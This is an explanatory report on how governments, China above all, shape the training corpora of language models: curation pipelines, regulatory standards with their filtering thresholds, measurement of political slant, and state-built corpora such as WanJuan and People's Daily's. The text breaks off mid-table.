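# How government-curated training corpora shape the values of language models

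## What a training corpus is and how a government can shape it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, by working through a very large collection of documents, called the pretraining corpus, and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) to improve its predictions. Most of a model's information about a country's parliament, wars or neighbours comes from this corpus. The corpus also influences the slant of the model's answers, to a degree that researchers are still measuring.

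China, Japan, Norway, the European Union and others now collect, license, filter or prescribe training text. A state-curated corpus is one that a government body, or an organisation acting on its instructions, has selected, filtered, licensed or compiled. Such a corpus is often used to train a national (or sovereign) model, a language model built or commissioned to serve one country's language, institutions and culture.

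### From web page to training text

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is one of the few developers that publish how they make a corpus. Its Olmo 3 is a fully open model, meaning anyone can download the parameters, training data and code. With the more common open-weight models, the parameters are public but the training data may be secret.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages gathered by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds. They first extracted the readable text from these pages and discarded the layout code. They also collected 238 million PDF files, mainly from academic sites, and converted them to plain text.

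The team then used simple rules to filter out spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, and everything not in English. This cut the number of web documents by 84.6%. Because web text is often copied, the team next deleted exact duplicates (67% of what remained), then near-duplicates, then passages that recur across pages. About 9.7 billion documents were left.

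The last step before training is weighting, or deciding how much of each kind of text to use. The resulting proportions are called the data mixture. For Olmo 3, software sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. The team then trained many tiny models on different mixtures, scored them on test tasks, and calculated which proportions would score best. The best mixture heavily favoured science and software. The team also repeated the best-graded pages up to seven times. When they swapped in tests that stressed other skills, the best mixture changed, so whoever picks the tests has considerable influence over the corpus. A ministry that wanted more national history in a model could get it by adding a history exam to the tests, without changing any documents. The finished Olmo 3 mixture came to 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from web pages and 0.04% from Wikipedia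 and its sister project Wikibooks.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese built from Arquivo.pt, Portugal's public web archive, using pages crawled between 1997 and 2024.

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw archive entries | 5.39 billion |
| After removing Brazilian and adult web addresses | 3.44 billion |
| After extracting text | 1.65 billion |
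| After language and quality rules | 731 million |
| After removing duplicates within each collection | 148 million |
| After quality scoring and removing duplicates across collections | 24.6 million |

Fewer than one in 200 entries made it into the final 41 billion tokens. Small technical decisions considerably affected how much text was kept. On a test collection, deleting very short and repeated lines before applying the quality rules, rather than leaving them in, raised the number of surviving documents by 19%.

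After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, a set of later and smaller stages, teaches it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and respond in a chosen manner. The model is trained on sample dialogues, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with a numerical reward for answers that pass a check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that this took 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, less than 1% of the pretraining total. Developers can also pretrain a finished model further on additional documents, which is called continued pretraining. This is far cheaper than starting afresh, so governments use it to adapt foreign models and researchers use it to test how a given body of text affects a model.

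### Five channels of government influence

This report uses "government" in the broad sense of *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which includes ministries and agencies, state-backed research bodies, and private firms that the state can, through contracts or regulation, get to put national objectives first. Any of these can shape a corpus in five ways: by supplying text, forbidding it, licensing it from others, paying for or appointing the curator, and influencing the public media that crawlers collect.

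A government can shape a corpus by supplying text for it, as Portugal's web archive did. The archive let the corpus builders install a server inside its infrastructure, which made processing about twenty times faster than fetching pages through the public interface. The training data for an earlier Portuguese model had included 0.8 billion tokens from the same archive.

China is the obvious example of prohibition. Its regulations on generative AI require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. A company can comply by keeping such text out of the corpus, training the model to refuse, or both. Someone who sees only the model's answers will struggle to tell which approach the company took.

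Licensing matters because much well-edited text is in copyright or behind a paywall, and careful crawlers skip it. The crawler that gathered Olmo 3's PDFs, for example, did not bypass paywalls. A national library might hold scans of every newspaper printed in the country since 1950 and still need the publishers' consent before anyone trains on them. If the state pays for that consent, developers can add the newspapers to the corpus.

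A government can also shape a corpus by funding it. It doesn't need to read any documents, because it chooses the people who set the thresholds and the weights. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the €1 billion over five years that Spain allocated in 2022 to a plan for its languages with the roughly €30,000 a year that Slovakia has given its national corpus since 2002. How much influence funding gives a government is unclear, since *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) found that countries such as Thailand and Greece combine state, corporate and private investment.

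In the remaining channel, a government influences the text before any curator is involved. Chinese party newspapers and commercial newspapers both print articles that the central government has scripted. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls such material state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or selects, whether or not it appears under the government's name. State-owned outlets often have no paywall, so crawlers pick these articles up. Of the five channels, only this one reaches models that the government neither funds nor regulates, including those of American companies. It does not require a plan to influence AI, and Waight and colleagues believe the effect so far has been unintentional.

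### Language, law and the nation's image

Governments intervene in these ways for three reasons, which are easy to confuse. A government may want to cover a language that is underrepresented on the web. It may want developers to obey the law, especially on copyright and privacy. Or it may want to promote a view of the nation or of itself.

The Portuguese corpus serves the first two purposes. There is far more Brazilian than European Portuguese text online, so the builders tried to separate them. To comply with EU data protection law, they also deleted e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and the archive follows website owners' instructions to crawlers. Spain's language plan is harder to classify. According to Kayser-Bril, it explicitly aims to dominate AI services in Latin America, and its support for Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan may also be meant to outdo regional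 governments that lean towards independence.

Even a filter with a clear aim can have effects that nobody chose. Dropping every web address that ends in ".br" is a decision about dialect, but it also removes what Brazilian newspapers and historians wrote about Portugal, including the colonial period. The loss is partial, since automatic classifiers still label about 15% of the final corpus as Brazilian. Vinagre and colleagues did not measure whether it changes a model's answers about history.

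A curator who honours every publisher's opt-out ends up with a more government-friendly selection of news. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) sorted the state and public media in English web crawls into editorially independent outlets, such as the BBC, and controlled ones, such as Russia's RT. From late 2024, the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, most likely because those publishers told crawlers to stay away. Pages from controlled outlets fell much less, so their share of the total rose from around 60% to 93% by mid-2025, or to 82% using outlet labels from 2022.

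Privacy rules may also skew a corpus. Ettinger and colleagues removed 4.9% of their PDFs at the privacy step, based on whether each document was of a type meant for the public. This test is sensible, but it favours institutions, which publish, over individuals, whose letters and case files are left out.

### What "values" can mean in a measurable form

For measurement purposes, a model's values are stable patterns in its answers. Researchers have four main ways to detect them, and each misses something.

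Valence is how favourable or unfavourable an answer is towards a government, leader or institution. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to a model in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants pick the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. Questions unrelated to China served as a control. The method gives a clear number and still works on newer systems. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the multi-country version of the audit on GPT-5.5. But valence doesn't measure accuracy, since a favourable answer can be true. The English answer used as the baseline is also slanted, and a company could close the gap between languages by translating every question into English internally, without reducing the influence on the model.

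Researchers can survey a model by asking it to agree or disagree with set statements. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) uses 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, for instance that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Models often change their answer when the wording changes, so the study uses six versions of each statement and twelve forms of instruction, and draws thirty answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. The average for each policy issue runs from −1 (always against) to +1 (always for). A score near zero can come from a model that is balanced or from one that flips back and forth. Because the statements are drawn from European elections, they cover welfare, migration and the environment, but little about loyalty to a ruling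 party or reverence for a founding leader.

BorderLines is an existing test of how models answer questions about disputed territory, with 720 questions on 251 territories. The model has to name the country that a territory such as Crimea belongs to, and researchers compare its answers across the claimants' languages. Li and colleagues used it to study retrieval, where the model reads supplied articles when answering, so their results do not show what training on those articles would do. The test's correct answers come from Wikipedia, which some governments would contest. Because the model can only choose a country, the test also misses differences in wording, which express much of the political disagreement. For example, Russian state outlets write that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones write that Russia annexed it. This problem is worse for disputed history, since few historical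 disputes can be reduced to a choice between two names.

Refusals are the easiest behavior to count, but the totals may mislead. Between July and September 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded refusal rates of 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5, and 2.5% to 2.7% for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's rates fall between those of the two OpenAI models, but the topics its models refused included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, while GPT-5's included political animosity in general. Refusal counts also miss models that answer readily but in the official framing, a change that *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes.

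All four methods examine the finished model. A model's home region affects its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation rules it follows, and *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* warns that these influences are hard to separate from the outside. To attribute an answer to the corpus, a researcher needs to see the corpus or run an experiment that changes it.

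### A worked example: 1% of the corpus, 20% of the politics

Suppose a corpus holds one million documents of equal length, and 10,000 of them, or 1%, are state text. Suppose too that 20,000 documents deal with national politics and that 4,000 of these are state text. The other 6,000 state documents are about football, the weather and the harvest. State text then supplies 20% of the political documents:

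share of politics that is state text = (share of state text that is political × share of corpus that is state text) ÷ share of corpus that is political = (0.40 × 0.01) ÷ 0.02 = 0.20

The 20% matters more for political answers because a model predicts each word from the words before it. A question about the prime minister's reforms resembles the political documents, so what the model learned from them mostly determines how the answer continues. The 980,000 documents on other subjects taught the model grammar and general knowledge, but they have little effect on whether it writes that the reforms "succeeded" or "stalled".

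In a hypothetical corpus, 90% of the state's political documents favour the government, compared with 40% of the others. If state text counts for 1% of the relevant evidence, the overall favourable share is 40.5%, barely above the 40% it would be without any state text. If state text counts for 20%, the share rises to 50%.

If the publishers of half of the 16,000 non-state political documents opt out, state text becomes a third of the political documents and the favourable share rises to about 57%. State text still makes up 1.0% of the whole corpus, so an auditor who checks only that figure would miss the change.

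A modest amount of material can make up a large part of a model's training text on a political subject, because political text is generally scarce. Ceron and colleagues found a discernible left or right leaning in about 5.4% of the pretraining documents they sampled, excluding code and mathematics, and in about 2.5% of post-training documents. In the Chinese part of one open web corpus, Waight and colleagues matched under 2% of all documents to state-coordinated media, but up to 24% of those that mention certain leaders or institutions.

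Some evidence suggests that models follow the balance of text on a topic. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares models' answers on US Supreme Court cases with the pretraining documents about those cases, and Ceron and colleagues describe the correlation it finds as strong. In their own study of eight policy issues, they found an average correlation of 0.88 between the stance of the documents and that of the model. Eight issues are not many, and a correlation does not establish that changing the documents would change the model. They also found that four pretraining corpora with different curation leaned the same way on nearly everything, so routine cleaning for quality probably does little to change political direction, but governments select by source or topic, which is a different kind of intervention.

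The arithmetic assumes that a model reproduces the proportions it has read, which is only roughly right. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. That should help with a date or a sum, but it is less clear that it helps with whether a government is good. Waight and colleagues suspect that consistent phrasing makes material easier for a model to learn. If so, official text repeated in nearly the same words across hundreds of newspapers could influence the model more than its 20% share would suggest, unless the curator's duplicate filter removes the copies first.

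## China's rules on what training data may contain

China regulates training text through two sets of binding rules and two recommended technical standards. Jia and Long (2025), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, pointed out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that China had no statute devoted to AI at the end of 2025, so regulators had to build on general laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information.

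### Two sets of rules and two standards

The older rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which seven government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the English text under the title *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the core socialist values, twelve terms that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. It also bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or spreads "fake and harmful information", among other things.

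Article 7, which covers training data, is milder. Providers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, get consent for personal information and work to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of the data. The article does not mention core socialist values, and Article 4 mentions the selection of training data only in its clause against discrimination. On their own, the 2023 Measures therefore restrict political content mainly in a service's output. They cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a university that trains a model for its own research is exempt. But a company that trains one model for both Chinese and foreign users will in effect apply the Chinese rules to both.

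The two technical standards are more specific about the corpus. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration issued them on 25 April 2025, and they took effect on 1 November 2025. One (the "service standard" below) covers generative AI services as a whole. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The other (the "data standard") covers only pretraining and post-training data, and its Chinese text is SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025).

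Both standards have the prefix GB/T, which marks them as recommended, and the catalogue entry for the data standard, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), also lists it as recommended. A company therefore doesn't break the law merely by departing from them. But it has good reason to comply, because the service standard is meant to support the official filing and testing of AI services, and Article 7 of the 2023 Measures also binds providers to the "regulatory requirements" of the departments in charge. There is some evidence that companies do comply. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China follow the national standards on one commercially important point, the use of customers' conversations for training.

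The newer binding rules, in effect since 15 July 2026, apply to companion AI: services, such as virtual partners, that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Article 11 requires pretraining and post-training data to conform to the core socialist values, according to the full translation in the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The 2023 Measures don't include this requirement, but the new rules cover only a small part of the market. Customer service, office assistants, education and ordinary question answering are exempt if they involve no lasting emotional interaction. The new rules supplement rather than replace the 2023 Measures, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

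| Document | Status | In force since | Main demand on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | Binding | 15 August 2023 | Lawful sources, consent, better quality |
| Service standard (GB/T 45654) | Recommended | 1 November 2025 | Drop sources with over 5% forbidden content and filter the rest |
| Data standard (GB/T 45652) | Recommended | 1 November 2025 | The same, with more detail on sources and records |
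| Interim Measures on companion AI | Binding, narrow scope | 15 July 2026 | Conform to core socialist values |

### The forbidden categories

The standards count 29 kinds of "illegal and unhealthy" information in training data. Twelve of them are commercial or personal wrongs, such as copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets, defamation and breach of privacy. Nine are forms of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, gender, age or occupation. The remaining eight come under the heading of violating core socialist values:

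- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security or harming the national image
- inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit

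Many countries ban some of this material. The ban on harming the national image is much broader, because the list makes no exception for accurate reporting. A true account of a famine or a mining disaster could violate the ban. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of an earlier draft of the data standard, comments that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

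Companies have to turn the list into software to apply it to billions of documents. The service standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week, with at least 200 for each of the eight political categories and 100 for each kind of discrimination. It also recommends classifiers, which are programs that sort documents by type. The data standard adds that every language needs its own keywords and classifiers. Keywords are a crude tool because a filter for the name of a banned movement will also catch a police report on it, a scholarly history and perhaps the government's own denunciation.

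### From the source to the training run

Before collecting data from a source, a company should check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is forbidden, the company should not collect from that source. After collection, it should sample the data again and apply the same limit to decide whether it may train on it. It should also label each document with its source, by web address, dataset name or contract, and then filter the remaining data.

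The 5% limit affects what a model can learn more than the filter does. Suppose a news site has 10,000 pages. If 400 of them are forbidden, the company can keep the site, and the filter removes at most those 400 and any harmless pages it flags by mistake. If 600 are forbidden, the company loses all 10,000 pages, including 9,400 harmless ones about sport, cooking or local elections. A Taiwanese newspaper that regularly covers mainland politics might well exceed the limit, while a Communist Party newspaper almost certainly would not, since its editors work under similar restrictions. The standards do not mention state media, but they probably raise its share of the remaining political text, much as publishers' opt-outs do in English web crawls.

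Each type of data, such as English text or computer code, must also come from several sources, and under SAMR's standard each source must supply at least 1% of its type. No type can therefore have more than 100 sources, but a web crawl covers millions of sites. A company that uses a crawl can comply only by counting the whole crawl as one source. The inspection method seems designed for this, since it applies the 1% minimum to open-source datasets.

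How the 5% limit applies also depends on what counts as a source. If a whole crawl is one source, individual sites in it can exceed the limit as long as the crawl overall does not, but if each site is a source, every site must meet the limit. The service standard allows both readings, because it defines a source as "a domain name, a data provider, an open-source training dataset, or the like".

A company that trains on foreign data must combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same training batch. CSET notes in its translation that the Chinese term for "foreign" also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Neither standard specifies a number for "reasonable", and inspectors are told only to look for records of the mixing.

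The rules are stricter for post-training data, which should contain no known forbidden content after filtering. Data used to teach a model values must also be consistent with "human values or ethics". The phrase "socialist values" does not appear in that requirement, although the 29 categories still apply.

### How the final data standard differs from the draft

CSET's English translation of the data standard, published in November 2025, uses the March 2024 draft. At the time, CSET had not found a full public copy of the final text. The final text is now available in Chinese, and anyone who relies on the translation will miss several of the strictest rules.

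| Subject | Draft, March 2024 | Final text, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content in a source | No limit | At most 5% |
| Share of each source | No minimum | At least 1% of its data type |
| Foreign data | No rule | Mix with domestic data |
| Forbidden documents | Identify and record; filter "adequately" | Filter all data before training |
| Data for teaching values | No rule | Consistent with human values or ethics |
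| Sample for checking records of origin | 100 per type of source | 1,000 per type of source |
| Check of the whole corpus | 4,000 items by hand at 96%, 10% by machine at 98% | The same |

The list of 29 categories did not change between the draft and the final data standard, although the final version refers to the list in the service standard instead of printing its own copy. The main change is that the final text requires companies to discard whole sources. The draft relied on labelling, and required a company to know what was in its corpus and reduce the chance that a model would produce forbidden content.

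### A worked example: 4,000 documents out of a billion

The last check before training is a sample of the whole corpus. Inspectors, or the company's own staff, read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of forbidden content:

failures allowed = 4,000 × (1 − 0.96) = 160

They also run keywords or classifiers over at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. For a corpus of a billion documents, a 10% sample is 100 million documents, of which 2 million may fail. Scaled up to the whole corpus, the two limits allow about 40 million forbidden documents, of which software should be able to recognise no more than about 20 million.

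The manual check measures the overall rate of forbidden material quite well with a sample of 4,000, even in a corpus of a billion documents, because its precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. A corpus in which 3.5% of the material is forbidden will pass about 96% of the time, while one with 4.5% will pass about 7% of the time.

The final sample is much worse at detecting particular subjects. If 100,000 of the billion documents discuss one banned protest, a sample of 4,000 will miss all of them about two-thirds of the time. In the previous section's hypothetical corpus, only 2% of the documents were about politics, so every one of them could be forbidden and the corpus could still pass both checks. What happens to a sensitive subject depends on the keyword list and the 5% limit, and the final sample will hardly ever show what happened.

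The pass rates set how much a company's filter may miss. They do not permit the company to keep 40 million forbidden documents, since it is supposed to have filtered everything beforehand. SAMR's standard also has a second, much stricter manual check. Inspectors take at least 1,000 documents from the filtered data, and any forbidden one must already be on record and excluded from training. A corpus that barely met the 96% rule would have about 40 forbidden documents in a sample of 1,000. Even a corpus with one undetected forbidden document in every 1,000 would fail nearly two-thirds of the time. If inspectors apply this clause literally, the 96% rule is redundant, and it is unclear how they reconcile the two.

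### Does the law require approved text?

Nearly all of these provisions exclude text from training data. None of the four documents requires developers to pretrain models on particular texts, such as a leader's collected speeches.

The December 2025 draft of the companion rules told providers to use datasets that "reflect excellent traditional Chinese culture", and Geopolitechs doubted that companies could turn this into concrete compliance measures. The final text dropped the phrase but kept the duty to conform to core socialist values. A document can meet that duty simply by not conflicting with those values, as a washing machine repair manual would.

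Other requirements are weaker. The rule on foreign data obliges a company to include some domestic text but lets it choose which. The service standard also obliges models to answer all questions except obviously extreme ones and those meant to elicit forbidden content. Companies are supposed to test this with at least 500 questions, covering China's political system, image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. If the filter has removed critical accounts of these subjects, official accounts are likely to make up much of what the model can draw on to answer.

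In the 2023 Measures, the Chinese government also promises public platforms for training data, and state bodies now build their own corpora. So far the government has supplied approved text without requiring companies to use it.

### Reviews of models and their training data

Article 17 of the 2023 Measures requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. AGORA's text does not define the phrase, but a general chatbot that discusses current affairs seems to qualify. Under Article 19, providers must explain the sources and types of their training data, and how they labelled it, when an inspector asks. They must also provide technical help and data.

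The service standard describes what an assessor should check, and much of it is paperwork. The assessor reads at least 10% of the company's records on its sources and confirms that the company rejected sources above the 5% limit. For data that the company gathered itself, the assessor checks 1,000 items for a timestamp and an origin, then another 100 to see whether any came from a site that forbids crawlers. The assessor also makes similar checks on contracts for purchased data and interviews the person in charge of intellectual property. The manual and machine checks of the corpus come after that.

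The assessment also covers the finished model. In CSET's translation, the rules call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly and covering all 29 categories plus two that concern unreliable answers in fields such as medicine and finance. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable before any separate filter screens them. The rules also call for a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse.

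Companies carry out much of this themselves. The data standard is written for self-assessment and for outside testing firms, while the service standard is intended as a reference for regulators. An inspector who sees only a company's records has to trust that they match the corpus. The requirement to label every document with its origin is therefore important, because it allows someone to pick a document at random and trace it to its source.

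Under the companion rules, a provider must submit an assessment report to the provincial branch of the CAC when it launches a service, when new technology substantially changes the service, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The report must cover how the provider handled its training data. The branch reviews these reports every year. If a provider has not done the assessment properly, the branch can order a new one and, where necessary, inspect the premises.

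The fines are modest for a large company. The companion rules set them at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) in serious cases, and up to 200,000 yuan in cases of harm to users' lives or health. Jia and Long noted that the draft had no fines of its own. Under both sets of rules, regulators can also order a company to suspend or stop its service, a much greater threat to a business with millions of users.

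### Arguments for the rules and against them

The data standard's introduction justifies a common standard for companies on technical grounds, saying that training data directly determine the quality and safety of what generative AI produces and that collecting and processing the data carries risks. The 2023 Measures describe their aim as giving equal weight to development and security. Companies subject to the standards also helped write them. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business helped draft both, and DeepSeek helped draft the service standard.

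Much of what the standards ask for would be uncontroversial elsewhere. They tell companies to check for poisoned data (text that an attacker plants to corrupt a model), keep private information out and respect copyright. They also require companies to record the origin of every document, which would help outside auditors, including any who wanted to measure how much state media a corpus contained.

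Officials justify the rules on companion AI by pointing to users' vulnerability. Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, listed upholding human dignity, preventing addiction and protecting life as aims in an official commentary that Geopolitechs summarises. The CAC's statement, reported in Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026), cites national security and the public interest as well as users' rights.

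*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026), from Fudan University, offers a more philosophical defence, comparing the draft companion rules with laws in New York and California. In Xin's account, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and leave users to decide for themselves, except in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's approach treats users as potentially vulnerable and builds values into the design. Xin makes a good point about neutrality, since every corpus reflects someone's choices. But this supports deliberate curation in general, and does not show that a government should do the curating or that criticism of the government belongs on the same list as pornography and stolen trade secrets.

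Some criticism from within China concerns the supply of data. Lin (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, finds that Chinese training data are too scarce, too poor in quality and too scattered, partly because of regulation. Lin recommends regulating training data leniently and model output strictly. The standards, at least on paper, are stricter about the corpus, with pass rates of 96% and 98% for the corpus and 90% for the answers. These figures are not directly comparable, because many of the test questions are designed to provoke bad answers. Jia and Long expect the companion rules to raise providers' costs and restrict their services' output.

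The broader objection is that filtering narrows what models learn. If a company removes every document about an event, its model cannot explain the event, correct a false rumour about it or recognise when a user alludes to it. Companies may therefore have to put some of the material back. The service standard recommends training models on labelled examples of all the risks, and the companion rules recommend "negative sampling", or showing a model examples of what it should not produce. A model trained this way could learn that an event is forbidden as a subject without learning much about what happened.

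The size of the loss is uncertain. Measuring it would take two models, one trained on the filtered corpus and one on the same corpus before filtering. A Chinese model's silence about an event is weak evidence of filtering's effect, since post-training can also cause it. How strictly companies filter is also uncertain. CSET questions whether the more stringent measures are enforceable when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

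## Corpora built by Chinese state bodies

Chinese state bodies have been producing pre-screened training text since 2023. A company that must screen every document it trains on has good reason to want such text. The main collections are a set of 50 billion tokens distributed by the internet regulator, the People's Daily "mainstream values" corpus, the WanJuan series from a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, and AoCang, a scientific corpus launched in July 2026. The People's Daily corpus is the most political and probably the smallest.

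### The regulator's 50 billion tokens

On 20 December 2023, a committee of the China Cyberspace Security Association announced the Chinese Basic AI Corpus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* reports that the corpus has 50 billion tokens in 100 million items. The average item is therefore about as long as a short news article. Developers can download the corpus from the Cyberspace Administration of China's website after registering and proving their identity.

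The Decoder describes the committee as part of the CAC, but Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and other companies initiated it that October, and its 58 founding members included universities, the national internet emergency centre and the Shanghai AI Laboratory (Gao, *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*). Some likely users of the approved text therefore belonged to the committee that released it. The Decoder says only that the government approved the text as consistent with its policies, and names no sources and no model trained on it.

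### The People's Daily corpus

People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, has been more open about what it selects for its corpus. Yuan Lei, its head of research and development, told a media conference that the corpus draws on Party newspapers and websites and on important Party and state documents, as People's Daily (2026) reported in January. At that time, the corpus held over 32 million texts, 5 million image-text pairs, and 320,000 question-answer pairs. If the texts averaged 600 tokens each, they would total about 20 billion tokens.

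The question-and-answer pairs are the most deliberately constructed part of the corpus. Staff write them by hand on subjects where language models do badly, and each pair goes through three reviews and three rounds of proofreading, according to Tang Weihong, who heads the website's research institute. Tang also said that the corpus was connected to more than ten mainstream models and was correcting their deviations, but did not name the models or give any measurements. "Connected" could mean that developers train models on the corpus, that models retrieve information from it, or that software checks the models' answers against it.

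Yuan promised to give outsiders access to some of the basic texts, covering values, culture and news facts, and to let them use a basic version of the website's corpus-building tools for free.

In June 2026 the website launched a platform to help other media organisations turn their archives into training data. It built the platform with members of its "mainstream values corpus" alliance. According to People's Daily, China Telecom's cloud business provides computing power, the AI company iFlytek and the academic database CNKI supply tools for cleaning and labelling, and Peking University helps with standards. The newspaper also reported that Jinghua Misuan, a company with roots in Tsinghua University, contributes encrypted computing to protect text as it circulates. Regional newspapers' archives would bring in many copies of the same centrally scripted articles, unless the platform removes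 duplicates.

### WanJuan

The Shanghai AI Laboratory compiled WanJuan, whose name means "ten thousand scrolls". *WanJuan* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a first release with 624 million text documents, totaling about one terabyte. English web pages make up 61% and Chinese web pages 35%. The rest are Chinese laws, news articles, exam questions, patents, textbooks and encyclopedia entries. The release also includes 22 million illustrated articles and about 1,000 videos from two state broadcasters, China Media Group and Shanghai Media Group. The laboratory used the dataset to train its own model, InternLM.

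He and colleagues called the text "value-aligned" in the fairly narrow sense that they had trained classifiers to flag pornography, violence, gambling, attacks and other toxic content, and removed the flagged text. Pierson and Wang, in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, a New York Times analysis from August 2026, report that the laboratory designed WanJuan to align with "mainstream Chinese values". The filters are weak evidence for this, since many Western developers remove much the same material. Any political slant is more likely to come from the sources. The 7 million news articles are about 3% of the Chinese documents, but they could be a much larger share of the documents about politics.

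In January 2025 the laboratory released a second corpus, named after the Silk Road. *WanJuanSiLu* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports 312.7 billion tokens in five languages: 87 billion in Korean, 74 billion in Vietnamese, 63 billion in Russian, 57 billion in Arabic and 32 billion in Thai. The text comes from public web pages, literature and patents. *WanJuan·SiLu Multimodal Multilingual Corpus* describes a later version that adds Serbian, Hungarian and Czech, along with images, audio and video. The licence lets anyone share and adapt the data, even commercially, if they credit the source.

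The team screened this corpus with a blacklist of websites, a list of sensitive words, and a classifier for pornography, gambling, drugs and violence. Language experts and "content security specialists" helped refine the word list. Yu and colleagues explain how they ranked the words but do not say what the words are.

Their figures suggest that the unpublished lists may matter more than the classifier. After removing duplicates, the team had 0.7% of the raw data left. Safety filtering and sorting by theme reduced this to 0.4%, a loss of roughly a third to a half, allowing for rounding. But when people inspected a sample, they found safety problems in only about 4.5% of the documents. In tests, the classifier caught 72% of harmful documents and wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless ones:

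share flagged = (0.045 × 0.72) + (0.955 × 0.061) ≈ 0.09

The classifier would therefore remove about 9% of the documents. The blacklist, the word list or the sorting by theme must account for most of the other removals, and it is unclear how many of those were political.

### AoCang

The National Science Library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences built the AoCang corpus with nearly 100 research institutions, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). The corpus, named after the largest state granary of the Qin dynasty, combines 150 million research papers, 120 million patents and 5 million scientific books with more than 320 petabytes of scientific data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Software cleans, organises and enriches this material, then turns it into training data.

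Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Sciences Releases sci-tech Corpus AoCang* (2026) describes one national database and seven specialised ones, in fields such as mathematics, chemistry and astronomy. The library's director, Qu Jiansheng, hopes the corpus will fill gaps in models' specialist knowledge and correct errors in their reasoning.

AoCang also has the best-documented users. The academy says its own scientific model, ScienceOne, reasoned better in initial tests. Developers are integrating the corpus into the commercial models Doubao and Qwen and into Ant Group's medical model. The academy has not settled the terms of access but is considering a mix of public access and paid services.

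### What a small corpus can do

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their corpora, so the table uses for comparison the 5.93-trillion-token corpus of Olmo 3, the fully open model described earlier. The estimate for the first WanJuan release assumes four bytes of text per token, as in the Silk Road release.

| Corpus | Size | Relative to Olmo 3's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| People's Daily | 32 million texts, perhaps 20 billion tokens | 0.3% |
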